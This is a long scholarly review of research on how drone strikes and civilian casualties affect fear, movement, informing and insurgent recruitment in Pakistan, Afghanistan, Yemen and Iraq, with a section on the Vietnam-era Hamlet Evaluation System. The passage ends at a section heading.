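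In a survey by the New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow, only 10 per cent of respondents thought the United States' real purpose in the war on terror was to defeat al-Qaeda and its allies, while 77 per cent thought it was to weaken and divide the Muslim world and ensure American domination. Asked whether Pakistan's military should carry out its own drone strikes in the tribal areas, 38 per cent said yes and 34 per cent said it should never do so. Many people who rejected American drones evidently objected to American use of the weapon rather than to the weapon itself.

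The same respondents placed little blame on the Pakistani army, which was secretly helping the Americans. Forty per cent held the United States most responsible for the violence in the tribal areas, and fewer than 7 per cent named the Pakistani military and its intelligence service. Some respondents may have been afraid to name the army, and the secrecy of its help probably also protected its reputation.

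Tahir and Ahmad point out that someone who supports drones may stop supporting them when one kills a relative. Even if opinions never changed, polls would be a poor guide to recruitment. If strikes drove one in a thousand of a district's 500,000 adults to take up arms, the militants would gain 500 fighters, but a random sample of 1,000 adults would include only about one of them. Shah's interviewees could speak about their whole clan or village, so they were more likely to notice such recruits, if the recruits' families were willing to talk about them.

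## Living under constant surveillance from the air

People change their behavior when a drone is overhead, for example by keeping a child home from school or hurrying through a funeral. Attack counts and polls don't record most of these changes. Researchers know about them mainly from long interviews with people who lived under drones in Pakistan and Afghanistan, and from phone records in Yemen.

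### What people from North Waziristan described

The best-known collection of testimony is *Living Under Drones* (2012), from Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law. The researchers interviewed 69 people from North Waziristan who had seen strikes or surveillance, survived a strike, or were related to a victim. They also spoke to doctors, journalists, officials and aid workers, conducting more than 130 interviews in all.

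Many of the 69 talked about the noise. A father of three compared the drones to mosquitoes, because he could hear them even when he couldn't see them. A labourer wounded by shrapnel at the tribal council in Datta Khel said that when the sound kept him awake, he turned on the light and sat looking at it. Others described nightmares, loss of appetite and panic at sudden noises, and several took medicine for anxiety or depression. A Pakistani psychiatrist who treated people from Waziristan said some had anticipatory anxiety, a constant worry about a future danger that the patient cannot control.

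Some parents took their children out of school because they feared drones. One father did so after seeing three dead children in the rubble of a strike. Parents had some reason to worry, because a 2006 strike on a religious school in Bajaur killed more than 80 people, reportedly including 69 children. Children also lost schooling because militants were blowing up schools in the tribal areas, and some left to earn money after a strike had killed or disabled the family's breadwinner.

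People also avoided gathering. Missiles had hit funerals, so some residents stopped attending them. Families had fewer guests, and a teenager said he and his friends used to sit together until one in the morning but now went straight home in the evening. The most serious loss was probably the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes. Two men who had each lost their father at Datta Khel said people no longer dared to hold one. Without a jirga, a land dispute that the elders might have settled in a day could last for years or turn violent.

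Many residents believed that paid informers marked targets by hiding small tracking chips in cars and houses. The researchers could not confirm that the chips existed, but the belief still turned people against one another. One man said people planted chips on their enemies' houses to settle feuds, and another said his village watched strangers and did not let them wander freely. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2012) described people who were reluctant to invite neighbours home because they did not know who the informers were.

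### How the researchers found their interviewees

The British charity Reprieve proposed the research to Stanford in December 2011. Its Pakistani partner, the Foundation for Fundamental Rights, which represents drone victims in court, arranged most of the interviews with the 69 people from North Waziristan, nine of whom were its clients. The two organisations also paid for most of the interviewees' travel, and their staff sat in on some interviews. The law schools say that they designed the project, analysed the information and wrote the text independently, and that nobody paid the interviewees for taking part.

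The Pakistani army kept foreigners out of the area, so interviewees travelled to Islamabad or Peshawar, some for several days and through dozens of checkpoints. All those who travelled were men, so most of the information about women's lives came from their husbands, sons and fathers, or from health workers.

In Good Authority's *Ethical and methodological issues in assessing drones civilian impacts in Pakistan*, the political scientist Christine Fair objects that the interviewees had put themselves forward as victims, and considers Reprieve's role a conflict of interest. The researchers were not neutral about the policy either. The same team planned the advocacy that followed, according to Stanford Law School's *Living Under Drones* page. Nextgov's *What to make of U.S. drone strikes in Pakistan* (2012) criticises the reliance on a group whose stated mission is to end drone use in Pakistan,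 but concludes that the findings should not be discarded.

*Why advocacy driven reports on drones in Pakistan can be trusted*, a reply to Fair published by Good Authority, points out that Sebastian Abbott, whose research Fair recommends as a model, also found that the Datta Khel strike killed more than 40 elders. The reply concedes that the strikes in the advocacy reports may be atypical, and says nobody knows because of official secrecy.

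These criticisms matter most for judging how common the effects were. Interviews with survivors and bereaved relatives cannot show what share of a district lost sleep. But Shah's interviewees mostly endorsed the strikes, yet nearly a quarter said that drones harmed residents psychologically. Campaigners are therefore unlikely to have invented the problem, though it was probably less widespread than the 69 interviews suggest.

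It is also hard to know how much of the fear was due to drones. Nearly all the interviewees who said community life had deteriorated dated the change to the start of the strikes, and some remembered the time before as free of problems. Yet the Taliban were murdering elders in those years and the army was shelling villages, so people who stayed in after dark may have been avoiding those dangers as well as drones. In *Counting casualties and making casualties count*, published on Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory argues that drone strikes should not be isolated from the other military violence in the region, which included bombing by Pakistan's own air force.

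Researchers with more time have met the same obstacles. Madiha Tahir, who reported on the strikes for years before doing doctoral fieldwork in Pakistan, told Paul Gottinger in a 2013 interview, *Life Under Drones in Pakistan*, that North Waziristan was closed to outsiders. Tahir met residents in Bannu, a nearby town that they visited during the day to shop and do business. In *The Ground Was Always in Play*, Tahir describes a man who arrived in Islamabad with a story about a place called Laarh. Tahir had never heard of it until some months before, and spent several weeks asking reporters, refugees and friends what they knew. In *The U.S. drone programme, imperial air power*, Cachelin (2022) notes that the Pakistani military closely monitors the few researchers it does admit. Residents might well speak less freely to these researchers than to someone in Bannu.

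### Guessing which behaviour looks guilty

*The Drone Interface* (Edney-Browne, 2020) draws on 2017 interviews with 29 Afghans from provinces where American drones flew. Some had come to Kabul to talk, and others were refugees in Greece. Only two were women, and many had been injured or had lost relatives in strikes. Edney-Browne openly set out to strengthen the case against drones, which may have influenced the choice of interviewees and emphasis. But the interviews were open-ended, and some of the most useful passages describe ordinary chores.

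In one village in Wardak province, the farmers share an irrigation channel and draw lots for turns, some of which fall at night. One farmer, Mohammed, said if he hears a drone during a night turn, he switches off his torch and goes home. The water is then wasted, and his wheat dries out before his next turn. His neighbour Amidullah thought the Americans took anyone with a torch for an insurgent.

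Abdul Qodus, a farmer who lost his brother in a drone attack in 2015, no longer stays overnight with bereaved friends, a custom he values because it comforts the family. Ahmad, a young teacher, used to joke with his friends until late on summer nights. He now compares his life to being in a large prison. Edney-Browne says such people have begun to judge their own conduct as an American watching from above might, and calls this self-objectification.

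The villagers had to guess what the watchers could see. A pharmacy assistant had heard an American military spokesperson say that drones could see down to one inch. Some families closed their curtains because they believed the cameras were recording them indoors. Men who thought the cameras saw everything did not feel safe even if they had done nothing wrong, because they doubted that the people watching would understand what they saw.

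Edney-Browne also interviewed five American veterans of the drone programme, one of whom compared the work to sitting in a shopping mall and watching people walk by. This is evidence about the attackers, but it shows how differently the two sides could regard the same surveillance.

Earlier bombing in the region was less selective than drone strikes but easier to predict. Gregory explains in *Dirty dancing* that the British bombed villages on the north-west frontier of India between the world wars to punish whole communities. Their regulations required warning leaflets several days ahead and another 24 hours' notice before an attack, so families knew when to leave, even if they might lose their houses. Families living under drones were much less likely to lose their houses, but they could not know when a strike might come and usually had no clear idea how to avoid one.

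Some people were not afraid. Gregory describes Zubair, a twelve-year-old in North Waziristan who had grown used to the drones. On 24 October 2012, he heard one while helping his grandmother, Mamana Bibi, in the fields. "Why would I worry?" he said later. "Neither my grandmother nor I were militants." Two missiles killed her and wounded him. Selective violence is supposed to make people feel safe if they are not militants, and Zubair had felt safe for that reason until a single strike proved him wrong. Fear may therefore depend less on how often drones fly over a village than on whether its people know of an innocent person killed in a strike.

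The Afghan villagers still held funerals and weddings, but one man said they fed the guests quickly so that everyone could leave. Another drove to relatives in Kabul after several nights without sleep.

### Phone records from Yemen

Interviews depend on memory and on who agrees to talk. Bertolotti and colleagues avoided both problems by using more than 12 billion records of calls and texts made in Yemen between January 2010 and October 2012. The records came from about six million subscribers to one phone company, equal to nearly half of Yemen's adults. Each record includes the tower used, which gives the phone's approximate location. The researchers analysed 74 of the 108 American strikes in the period and left out the other 34 because they were in places without phone coverage.

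They counted people as exposed if they made a call within 15 miles (24 kilometres) of a strike around the time it happened. Most of these people were far outside the blast, which reaches about 20 metres. The researchers then compared each day's movements with those two days before the strike. In simplified form, the calculation is:

distance travelled on day *k* = usual distance for that strike area + *b*ₖ + error

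On the day of a strike, people travelled an average of 6.47 kilometres farther than on the baseline day, an increase of 24 per cent. Three weeks later, they were still travelling 2.47 kilometres farther than on the baseline day.

About 4,500 people, or 5 per cent of those exposed, left the area and stayed away for at least 24 hours. Half of them returned within five days, but about a quarter were still away after a month. Almost all of those who left were probably civilians, since 97 per cent went to government-held territory, while al-Qaeda's fighters usually fled to their own strongholds.

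People left even after strikes that killed no civilians, and nearly 90 per cent of the strikes caused no reported civilian casualties. But a strike that killed ten civilians led to about 41 more people being away thirty days later than a strike that killed none.

News of the strikes spread quickly. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision*, by the same researchers, describes a strike on Khanfar Mountain, near the town of Ja'ar, shortly after midnight on 18 March 2012. It reportedly killed 18 al-Qaeda fighters and no civilians. Calls from the area rose by 75 per cent within ten minutes, and the people who received those calls doubled their outgoing calls over the next hour and a half. Across all 74 strikes, about 85,000 people were exposed, and another 84,000 received a call from one of them within 80 minutes. The call records do not include what anyone said, and many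 callers may only have wanted to tell their families that they were safe, so the records do not show that anger spread.

### How far the phone records can be trusted

The results measure the effect of strikes only if civilians' movements did not influence when strikes happened and nothing else caused both a strike and a change in movement. Bertolotti and colleagues found no unusual movement in the days before strikes, which supports the first assumption. To test the second, they checked that the strikes did not coincide with al-Qaeda attacks or known American ground operations.

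The Yemeni army's offensives are a harder problem, because strikes peaked during them and the war with al-Qaeda displaced some 545,000 people. Some of the people who left after a strike may have been fleeing an army advance that the strike supported. But a battle would usually drive people out over several days, and the records show a jump on the day of the strike.

The definition of exposure could also inflate the figures. A lorry driver who phones home while passing through the area counts as exposed, though he will be somewhere else the next day whether or not there is a strike. The records also show people's locations only when they use their phones, so a surge in calls can reveal journeys that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

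A comparison with other violence helps with this problem. Bertolotti and colleagues applied the same measures to five sudden events with unusually high casualties: a factory explosion, a bombing at the presidential palace, two other bombings and a gun attack on the national police academy.

| | 74 drone strikes | Five other events |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in distance travelled on the day | 24% | 8% to 84% |
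| Exposed people who left the area | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Exposed people still away after a month | 1.2% | None |

The immediate reaction to the other events was often stronger, with a larger percentage increase in movement after three of the five. But fewer people left, and all of them came back within thirty days. Passing travellers probably don't account for the whole difference, because they would have affected these figures too.

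The comparison is still rough because the two groups evidently lived in different kinds of places. Judging by the figures, people near the drone strikes normally travelled about 27 kilometres a day, while people near the other events travelled between five and nine. A resident of the capital who hears a bomb may have nowhere safer to go, whereas people in a contested rural district may have been thinking of leaving for months.

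Bertolotti and colleagues think fear of another strike is the most likely explanation. A drone can return to the same village the next day, whereas a suicide bomber dies in his attack. People may also have reacted to the reputation of drones in particular. The response was about as strong late in the period as early on, so Yemenis, unlike Zubair, do not seem to have become used to the strikes.

### When attacks fall but civilians stay afraid

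Mir and Moore attribute most of the fall in attacks in Waziristan to militants' fear of being watched and struck. Militants met less often, hid indoors and suspected one another of spying. Villagers changed their behaviour in similar ways, giving up their councils, going home early and suspecting their neighbours. A count of attacks would reflect only the change among militants.

It would be difficult to frighten only the militants, because they can copy whatever behaviour is known to be safe. If the Americans had reassured villagers by announcing that they would never strike a funeral or a man with a torch, commanders would have met at funerals and carried torches. The attacker therefore has a reason to keep the rules secret, which gives civilians reason to be afraid.

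Violence can fall while a government's position gets worse. In a hypothetical district, drones drive commanders into hiding, and attacks fall from ten a month to five. In the same months, the elders stop meeting, and farmers who used to report strangers to a local official stop making the trip because they are afraid of the road, so the official learns less about the district. If the drones leave, the commanders could be using their phones again within days, while the elders might need years to rebuild trust between families who have accused each other of planting tracking chips for the drones.

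Some of this withdrawal could help the attacker. Families that no longer have guests may also turn away militants who want a bed, and militants will find it harder to hide in a village that watches strangers. This depends on whether families can safely refuse armed men, and in Waziristan they often could not.

None of this evidence directly measures resentment. Bertolotti and colleagues suggest that disruption may have contributed to Yemenis' strongly negative opinions of American policy, but the poll they cite dates from several years after the phone records. By then Yemenis had other reasons for anger, including a Saudi-led bombing campaign that the United States supported.

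### Whether withdrawal means lost legitimacy

If people withdraw from politics but don't rebel, it is unclear whether the authority has lost legitimacy, because they may be submitting out of fear or because they have no organisation to join. Edney-Browne's 2019 article on the psychosocial effects of drones includes this withdrawal, or "depoliticisation", in its title. The loss of the jirga in North Waziristan is a plausible example. Elders who cannot meet cannot organise a protest against the strikes or a village's cooperation with the government, so a district may be quiet because its people have lost their usual way of complaining.

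But withdrawal is also weak evidence of lost legitimacy. Two farmers might both go home when they hear a drone. One believes the Americans are trying to kill the right people and wants to stay out of their way, while the other believes they don't care whom they kill. Their phone records would look the same, and neither has joined the insurgents, but only the second has stopped believing that the Americans have a right to use force there. The difference might appear only when a soldier asks each farmer who has been planting bombs on the road.

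Researchers could learn more by studying acts that require some trust in an authority, such as bringing it a dispute, reporting a crime or making a complaint. Mohammed and Amidullah asked the Afghan army to tell the Americans that farmers water their fields at night. They were afraid, but they evidently still thought that an official might listen and that the Americans might change what they did. Edney-Browne reports that drone attacks on civilians continued after that. The farmers presumably went to Afghan soldiers because they could not reach the drone operators, so their disappointment may have hurt the Afghan government's standing more than that of the United States.

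## Civilian deaths, blame and compensation

Civilian deaths can reduce support for the attacker, but the effect depends on whom people blame. A farmer whose brother is killed by a missile may blame the militants who were hiding next door, and his neighbours may excuse the killing as an accident. If they do blame the attacker, a few might join the insurgents, but most will probably do something safer, such as saying nothing when a patrol asks about strangers. An apology, payment or denial from the attacker may also change their minds.

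Researchers have tested these steps mainly in Iraq and Afghanistan, where foreign troops on the ground recorded attacks in detail. Their data include civilian deaths from checkpoint shootings and crossfire as well as air strikes, so the results apply to remote strikes only by analogy.

### Who gets the blame

People tend to judge their own group more kindly than they judge outsiders. *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai 2013) applies this idea to Afghanistan. If a Taliban bomb meant for a convoy kills a Pashtun villager, his neighbours may say that the war left the Taliban no choice, whereas if a foreign shell kills him, they are more likely to take it as proof of what foreigners are like. Many theories of civil war, including Kalyvas's, assume instead that civilians care mainly about survival and turn against whoever harms them.

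In January and February 2011, the survey's interviewers spoke to 2,754 men in 204 villages across five mostly Pashtun provinces, where the Taliban were strongest. The interviewers could not safely ask whether someone supported the Taliban, because about three other people were usually listening, and the survey firm had negotiated access to villages with Taliban leaders as well as elders.

The interviewers instead asked about four reforms that the Taliban and the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led foreign force, had both publicly endorsed. One was a plan to build new prisons to relieve overcrowding. Each man was randomly assigned to hear only the plan, to hear that it came from the Taliban, or to hear that it came from "foreign forces". Suppose that support averages 3.8 on a five-point scale among men who heard only the plan and 3.3 among those who heard that it came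 from foreigners. Because the assignment was random, the difference of 0.5 reflects dislike of the foreigners. Nobody listening could tell from one man's answer what he thought of them.

Men in these provinces who had suffered harm from ISAF supported it less and the Taliban more. Harm from the Taliban did not increase support for ISAF, and according to a 2011 version of the paper, it reduced support for the Taliban only slightly.

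Harm did not fall on these men at random, which weakens the causal claim. ISAF may have fought hardest in villages that already favoured the Taliban, and a man who hates foreigners may be quicker to blame them for a stray shell. Lyall and colleagues found only modest support for explanations based on territorial control or earlier violence, which answers part of this objection. The sample also left out women, large towns and provinces where most people are not Pashtun. In a Hazara or Tajik village, the Taliban might be the outsiders. *Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing*, by Lyall, Shiraito and Imai, surveyed 2,700 people in 100 Afghan villages and found that ethnic loyalty also affects how people feel about informing on insurgents.

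Afghans did sometimes punish the Taliban for harming them. In *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, Wright, Condra and colleagues used declassified military records and found that civilians responded to insurgent abuse by giving intelligence to the security forces. This need not contradict the survey, because cooperation can increase without foreign troops gaining legitimacy. A man whose son dies in a Taliban bombing may report the bomb-maker to an Afghan officer without thinking any better of the foreign troops.

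### What happened in Iraq after civilians died

Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, argue that in Iraq both sides paid for killing civilians. They used weekly data on 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009, with about 169,000 insurgent attacks from military records. The data on civilian deaths came from Iraq Body Count, an organisation that compiles press, hospital and morgue reports. In simplified form, their main equation is:

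change in attacks this week = *b*₁ × change in Coalition killings last week + *b*₂ × change in insurgent killings last week + controls + error

"Killings" here means civilians killed, and the attacks are those on Coalition and Iraqi government forces, per 100,000 residents.

Condra and Shapiro treat the number of deaths as largely a matter of luck, since a bullet may ricochet into a kitchen or an empty yard. The data give this some support. The number of attacks in a district had a correlation of 0.95 from one week to the next, but the number of civilians killed by the Coalition had a correlation of only 0.04. Future killings also did not predict present attacks, as they would if both were following the same trend.

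Attacks rose after the Coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. Condra and Shapiro then checked this by comparing weeks in districts with similar recent histories of violence. In that comparison, each civilian killed by the Coalition led to 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 residents in the following week. The median incident killed two people and the average district had about 277,000 residents, so a typical incident would lead to about 0.9 more attacks:

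0.16 × 2 × 2.77 ≈ 0.9

The increase lasted between two and five weeks, or less than four according to a 2010 draft.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The original equation gives 0.0027 attacks per 100,000 residents for each civilian killed, about a sixtieth of the later figure. At that rate, it would take around 67 typical incidents to produce one more attack. Condra and Shapiro point out that the two methods use different samples. A few weeks with very many deaths may also have lowered the equation's estimate, which assumes that each additional death has the same effect.

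The evidence that killing civilians hurt insurgents is weaker. In the comparison of similar weeks, the fall in attacks is small enough to be due to chance. Condra and Shapiro write that a typical insurgent incident leads to 3.6 fewer attacks in a mid-sized mixed district, but their coefficient implies about 0.4.

### When people stop giving information

Condra and Shapiro think attacks increased because civilians stopped telling the Coalition about insurgents. American units in Iraq generally wanted two independent sources before a raid, and one successful raid could cripple a local group for weeks. If one or two people stayed silent, insurgents could therefore carry out several attacks that a raid would have prevented.

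The pattern of attacks fits this explanation. After Coalition killings, insurgents carried out more shootings and roadside bombings, which neighbours can see them preparing. They fired fewer rockets and mortars, which they can launch from far away and which are harder for informers to prevent. The effect also appeared only in the more urban districts, where more people can see what insurgents are doing and insurgents have more trouble finding out who informed on them.

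*The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro 2021) tests the explanation with declassified records of tips to the Coalition from 13 Iraqi provinces over sixty weeks in 2007 and 2008. Shaver and Shapiro find that people gave fewer tips after government forces accidentally killed civilians and more after insurgents killed them. This is the best evidence for any single step between a death and an attack, because it measures what people did instead of inferring it from later violence.

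It doesn't show why they did it. An Iraqi might stay silent to punish the Americans, or only because he now thinks he could be shot visiting their base. Coalition officers also sometimes tried to get information by force. Condra and Shapiro cite a report that American troops bulldozed fruit groves near the village of Dhuluaya to punish farmers for not naming members of the resistance. A farmer who gave a name after that would have looked cooperative in the records.

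A drone campaign that needs few informants, like the one Mir describes in Waziristan, should suffer less when people stop giving information. The local police would still lose their informants, even though they had not fired the missile.

### Why the results for Afghanistan and Iraq differ

Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro compared the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq in a 2010 working paper. They found that attacks in Afghanistan increased after foreign forces killed civilians, but found no similar increase in Iraq. PRI's *Afghanistan avoid civilian deaths both strategic and moral imperative* (2013) reports that the Afghan data covered 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes, and that each incident of civilian casualties led to six more clashes on average. In a revised version of the paper, the estimate fell to one more attack in an average-sized district over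 the following six weeks.

The two results for Iraq conflict less than they seem to, because the studies looked for effects of different lengths. In Afghanistan, attacks increased over a longer period after a killing, with no immediate jump. The four researchers interpreted this as revenge, since an angry young man needs time to find a group and learn to fight. They found no such slow increase in Iraq. Condra and Shapiro examined changes from one week to the next. A search for lasting effects can easily miss an increase that is over in a month, especially one limited to certain districts.

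According to Condra and Shapiro, Iraqi insurgents had plenty of fighters and were held back mainly by the risk that someone would inform on them. When fewer people informed, the insurgents could immediately attack more often. The Afghan insurgency was more rural and seems to have been shorter of fighters, so a civilian death mattered mainly if it brought in recruits. The explanation is sensible, but it came after the results, and two countries are too few to test it.

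Official data on both wars may also hide how much killing civilians reduces public support. *Strategic Reporting*, a mathematical model of how governments and campaign groups report abuses, shows why. A government has little reason to hide a death that few people mind but a strong reason to hide one that would turn a province against it, so the deaths it records will mostly be those with small effects. Independent counts help, but the model suggests that campaign groups tend to undercount where governments do.

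### Apologies, payments and aid

Amends are acknowledgement, apology, payment or aid given after civilians are harmed. The law requires little of this. Gilbert, in *The Gift of War*, notes that no legal norms govern compensation for civilians in war. He adds that the American military paid families in Iraq and Afghanistan partly to win their support. *Service members reactions to amends for lawful civilian casualties* distinguishes these condolence payments from fuller amends. States may pay a small sum to express sympathy, but they rarely admit that they caused a lawful death or promise not to repeat it.

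In a 2020 study, Daniel Silverman matched records of 4,046 condolence payments that Coalition forces made in Iraq from 2004 to 2008 with data on civilian harm and insurgent attacks. He found that payments significantly reduced local violence, whether families received cash or other help. If people interpreted everything outsiders do in the worst light, the payments should have achieved little. Silverman argues that people learn something about the attacker's intentions from a payment. A family that believed the soldiers fired out of contempt may reconsider when an officer comes to the house.

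Officers chose whom to pay, which makes the effect of payments hard to measure. They could more easily visit families in districts that were already becoming calmer, so payments could coincide with a fall in violence that the money had not caused. *Restitution or Retribution?*, which studies payments to Iraqis whom the Coalition had wrongly detained, addresses a similar problem by using differences in payment that were plausibly unrelated to local violence. More payments were associated with fewer attacks, particularly of the kinds that informers can most easily prevent. The association was strongest in Sunni and mixed areas, so hostility to the Americans evidently did not make payments useless.

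In 2019, Jason Lyall reported a similar result for Afghanistan. He studied an American-funded programme that investigated 1,061 incidents of civilian harm between 2011 and 2013 and gave aid after about half of them. Lyall considered the choice of which incidents led to aid close to random, and found that Taliban attacks on ISAF fell where the aid arrived. In the 2011 village survey, ISAF's efforts to make up for harm also seemed to win back some support among the men it had harmed, but so few of them had received anything that this is weak evidence.

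Money may matter less than the admission that comes with it. *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (Lyall, Zhou and Imai, 2020) reports a randomised trial of job training and cash transfers among 2,597 young people in Kandahar considered at risk. Training alone had little effect on which side they supported. Cash alone did not raise incomes, and its effect on support for the government soon wore off. The cash was not compensation for a death, so the trial does not show that condolence payments fail, but it makes Silverman's result harder to explain by the money alone.

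*Costs of war condolence payments and the politics of killing civilians* objects that the military used the payments as a weapons system, and so treated dead Afghans and Iraqis as a means to an end. Evidence that payments reduce attacks does not answer this objection, and if anything supports it. A widow may accept the money because she has children to feed and still believe that the soldiers had no right to kill her husband, but none of these studies measured whether recipients believed this.

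Payments are also harder to arrange after a remote strike, because somebody has to find the family and admit who fired. The United States could hardly apologise for a strike in Pakistan while it kept its programme of strikes there secret.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

The United States admitted that a drone strike it carried out in Kabul during the last days of its evacuation was a mistake. Three days before the strike, an Islamic State bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and commanders expected another attack. Drone crews followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours. They mistook water containers in the car for explosives and fired when it reached the courtyard of a house. The missile killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, including seven children.

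General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, at first called the strike "righteous". Journalists visited the house, spoke to Ahmadi's colleagues and reconstructed his day from security camera footage. On 17 September, nineteen days after the strike, General Kenneth McKenzie called it a tragic mistake and apologised.

Ahmadi's brother Emal, whose three-year-old daughter Malika was among the dead, told the Associated Press that an apology was not enough. He wanted the United States to find and punish the people responsible. In October, the Pentagon offered the family condolence payments and help to move to the United States. An Air Force review found in November that the crew had made errors but had not broken the law, and in December the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone. A year after the strike, some relatives were still waiting to leave Afghanistan.

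The family received an admission and a promise of money, but not the punishment Emal Ahmadi had asked for. If amends work by showing good intentions, as Silverman argues, the delay probably also did damage, because the Americans apologised only after reporters had disproved their account. The wider political effect is impossible to measure, because American troops left the country the day after the strike and there were no later patrols for neighbours to help or attack.

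Reporters could reach the Ahmadis' house within days because it was in Kabul. A family in North Waziristan, which was closed to outsiders, could have suffered the same mistake without U.S. officials having to explain it.

### The arithmetic of recruitment

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded ISAF in 2009 and 2010, used the term "insurgent math" for the idea that every innocent person killed creates ten new enemies. On that assumption, whether a campaign leaves fewer insurgents or more depends on how many it kills for each civilian killed. Moshe Kress and Roberto Szechtman modelled this effect mathematically in 2009. In their model, poor intelligence causes the government to hit civilians, whose deaths bring the insurgents recruits.

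Suppose the government's fire kills *F* people. For a share of them, *μ*, good intelligence has led it to an insurgent. The rest of the fire falls on the population at random, and a share *s* of the population are insurgents. Then:

insurgents killed = *F* × [*μ* + (1 − *μ*) × *s*]

civilians killed = *F* × (1 − *μ*) × (1 − *s*)

change in insurgents = *r* × civilians killed − insurgents killed

where *r* is the number of recruits per civilian death.

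For example, suppose a province has 100,000 people, 1,000 of them insurgents, so *s* is 0.01. The government kills 100 people, and each civilian death produces one recruit.

| Share of fire guided by good intelligence | Insurgents killed | Civilians killed | Change in insurgents | Recruits per civilian death at which the government breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.2 | 19.8 | −60.4 | 4.1 |
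| 50% | 50.5 | 49.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 79.2 | +58.4 | 0.3 |

More firepower does not help a government with poor intelligence. If it kills 200 people instead of 100 in the last case, the insurgents gain about 117 men instead of 58. At McChrystal's rate of ten new enemies per civilian killed, and if all ten take up arms, the government would need good intelligence for about 91 per cent of its fire to keep the insurgency from growing.

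The silence Shaver and Shapiro measured would make this worse over time. If the government starts at 50 per cent and falls to 40 per cent because civilian deaths lose it informants, the next 100 killings would add about 19 insurgents instead of removing one. As the insurgency shrinks, the remaining insurgents may also be the hardest to find. Kress and Szechtman conclude that even under favourable assumptions, a government using force alone can contain an insurgency but not eliminate it.

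For the American campaign in Pakistan, the break-even point depends on whose count of the dead is right. New America's totals imply that the strikes killed about eight to ten militants for each civilian, so they would have reduced the militants' numbers unless each civilian death brought in more recruits than that. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's totals imply a break-even point of only three to five recruits per civilian death, assuming everyone it does not list as a civilian was a militant.

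Nobody has measured *r* in any of these wars. The Afghan study counted attacks, and an additional attack could come from ten new recruits or from existing fighters who faced fewer raids. Shah's interviews in North Waziristan suggest that *r* was close to zero there, but recruits' families had reasons not to talk to him. The number of insurgents and the share of fire guided by good intelligence are also uncertain, because attackers often do not know whom they have killed. The model leaves out people who join because a strike killed a militant, such as the militant's brothers.

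The number of recruits per death may not be constant, and *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) considers several ways it could vary. People might tolerate a few deaths and then join the insurgents in large numbers once the total passes some threshold, until there are no men left to recruit. Or recruitment might rise at first and then fall, as communities tire of the hardship the war brings them or the government cuts them off from the insurgents by force. If there is a threshold, a commander could kill a few civilians every month, see no increase in recruitment, and wrongly conclude that more deaths would not set off an uprising.

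## Bombing guided by a computer score in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, a computer that rated how secure each hamlet was helped American officers choose some of their bombing targets. The computer rounded its ratings, so a negligible difference could put a hamlet in a worse category. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, used this rounding to compare otherwise similar hamlets and measure the effects of bombing. The weapons were much cruder than a drone's missile, but the rounding is closer to random assignment than the weather over Waziristan is.

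### How the computer rated a hamlet

The United States and the South Vietnamese government were fighting the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency that North Vietnam supported. In 1967, the two governments set up the Hamlet Evaluation System to track how much of the countryside was secure. At first, American advisers graded each hamlet from A to E based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective measure. From July 1969, the advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some every month and others every quarter. They visited hamlets and interviewed residents, with help from South Vietnamese officials.

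The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and gave the hamlet a score for each group. It began by treating all five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), as equally likely. Each answer then changed the probabilities according to Bayes's rule:

P(class given the answer) = P(answer given the class) × P(class) ÷ P(answer)

Suppose one question asks whether the Viet Cong collected taxes in the hamlet that month. The designers think the answer would be yes in 2 per cent of A hamlets, 8 per cent of Bs, 20 per cent of Cs, 30 per cent of Ds and 40 per cent of Es. These figures add up to 100, so after a yes they become the new probabilities of the five classes. The program counts an A as 5 points and an E as 1, and takes the average:

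(5 × 0.02) + (4 × 0.08) + (3 × 0.20) + (2 × 0.30) + (1 × 0.40) = 2.02

A no would have given about 3.2. Further answers would move the score up or down in the same way.

The program then rounded each of the 19 scores to a whole number and combined them, two or three at a time, until one rating was left. To combine two scores, it took their average and rounded down. A hamlet's scores of 4.70 and 4.49 would therefore round to 5 and 4, and combine to 4. If the lower score had been 4.50, both would have rounded to 5, and the combined score would have been 5.

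The probabilities came from a survey of military officers in the field, whose answers varied widely. The designers dropped the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. The system was objective mainly in that it applied the same guesses to every hamlet. According to Dell and Querubin, large changes in the rating reflected changes in security, but the details of the calculation were arbitrary.

### From rating to bombing mission

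When officers planned the week's bombing missions, they considered the rating along with the military's goals in the region, the safety of friendly forces, the location of American combat units and enemy movements. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to fresh intelligence, and commanders planned most of these in advance to fill a quota. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions to assign an aircraft to a target, but the military shortened this process to plan more missions. Missions planned in this way were early AI-mediated decisions.

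Selective violence works by leaving people a way to be safe, but an individual family here had almost none, because residents could do little to improve their hamlet's rating. The probabilities were secret even from the advisers who filled in the forms, so a village elder could not have known which answers mattered most. The rating also covered the whole hamlet, so a family that opposed the Viet Cong had the same rating as neighbours who fed them. One American leaflet showed a ruined village and warned, "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this", but unarmed families could not easily make armed men leave.

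### Comparing hamlets on either side of a line

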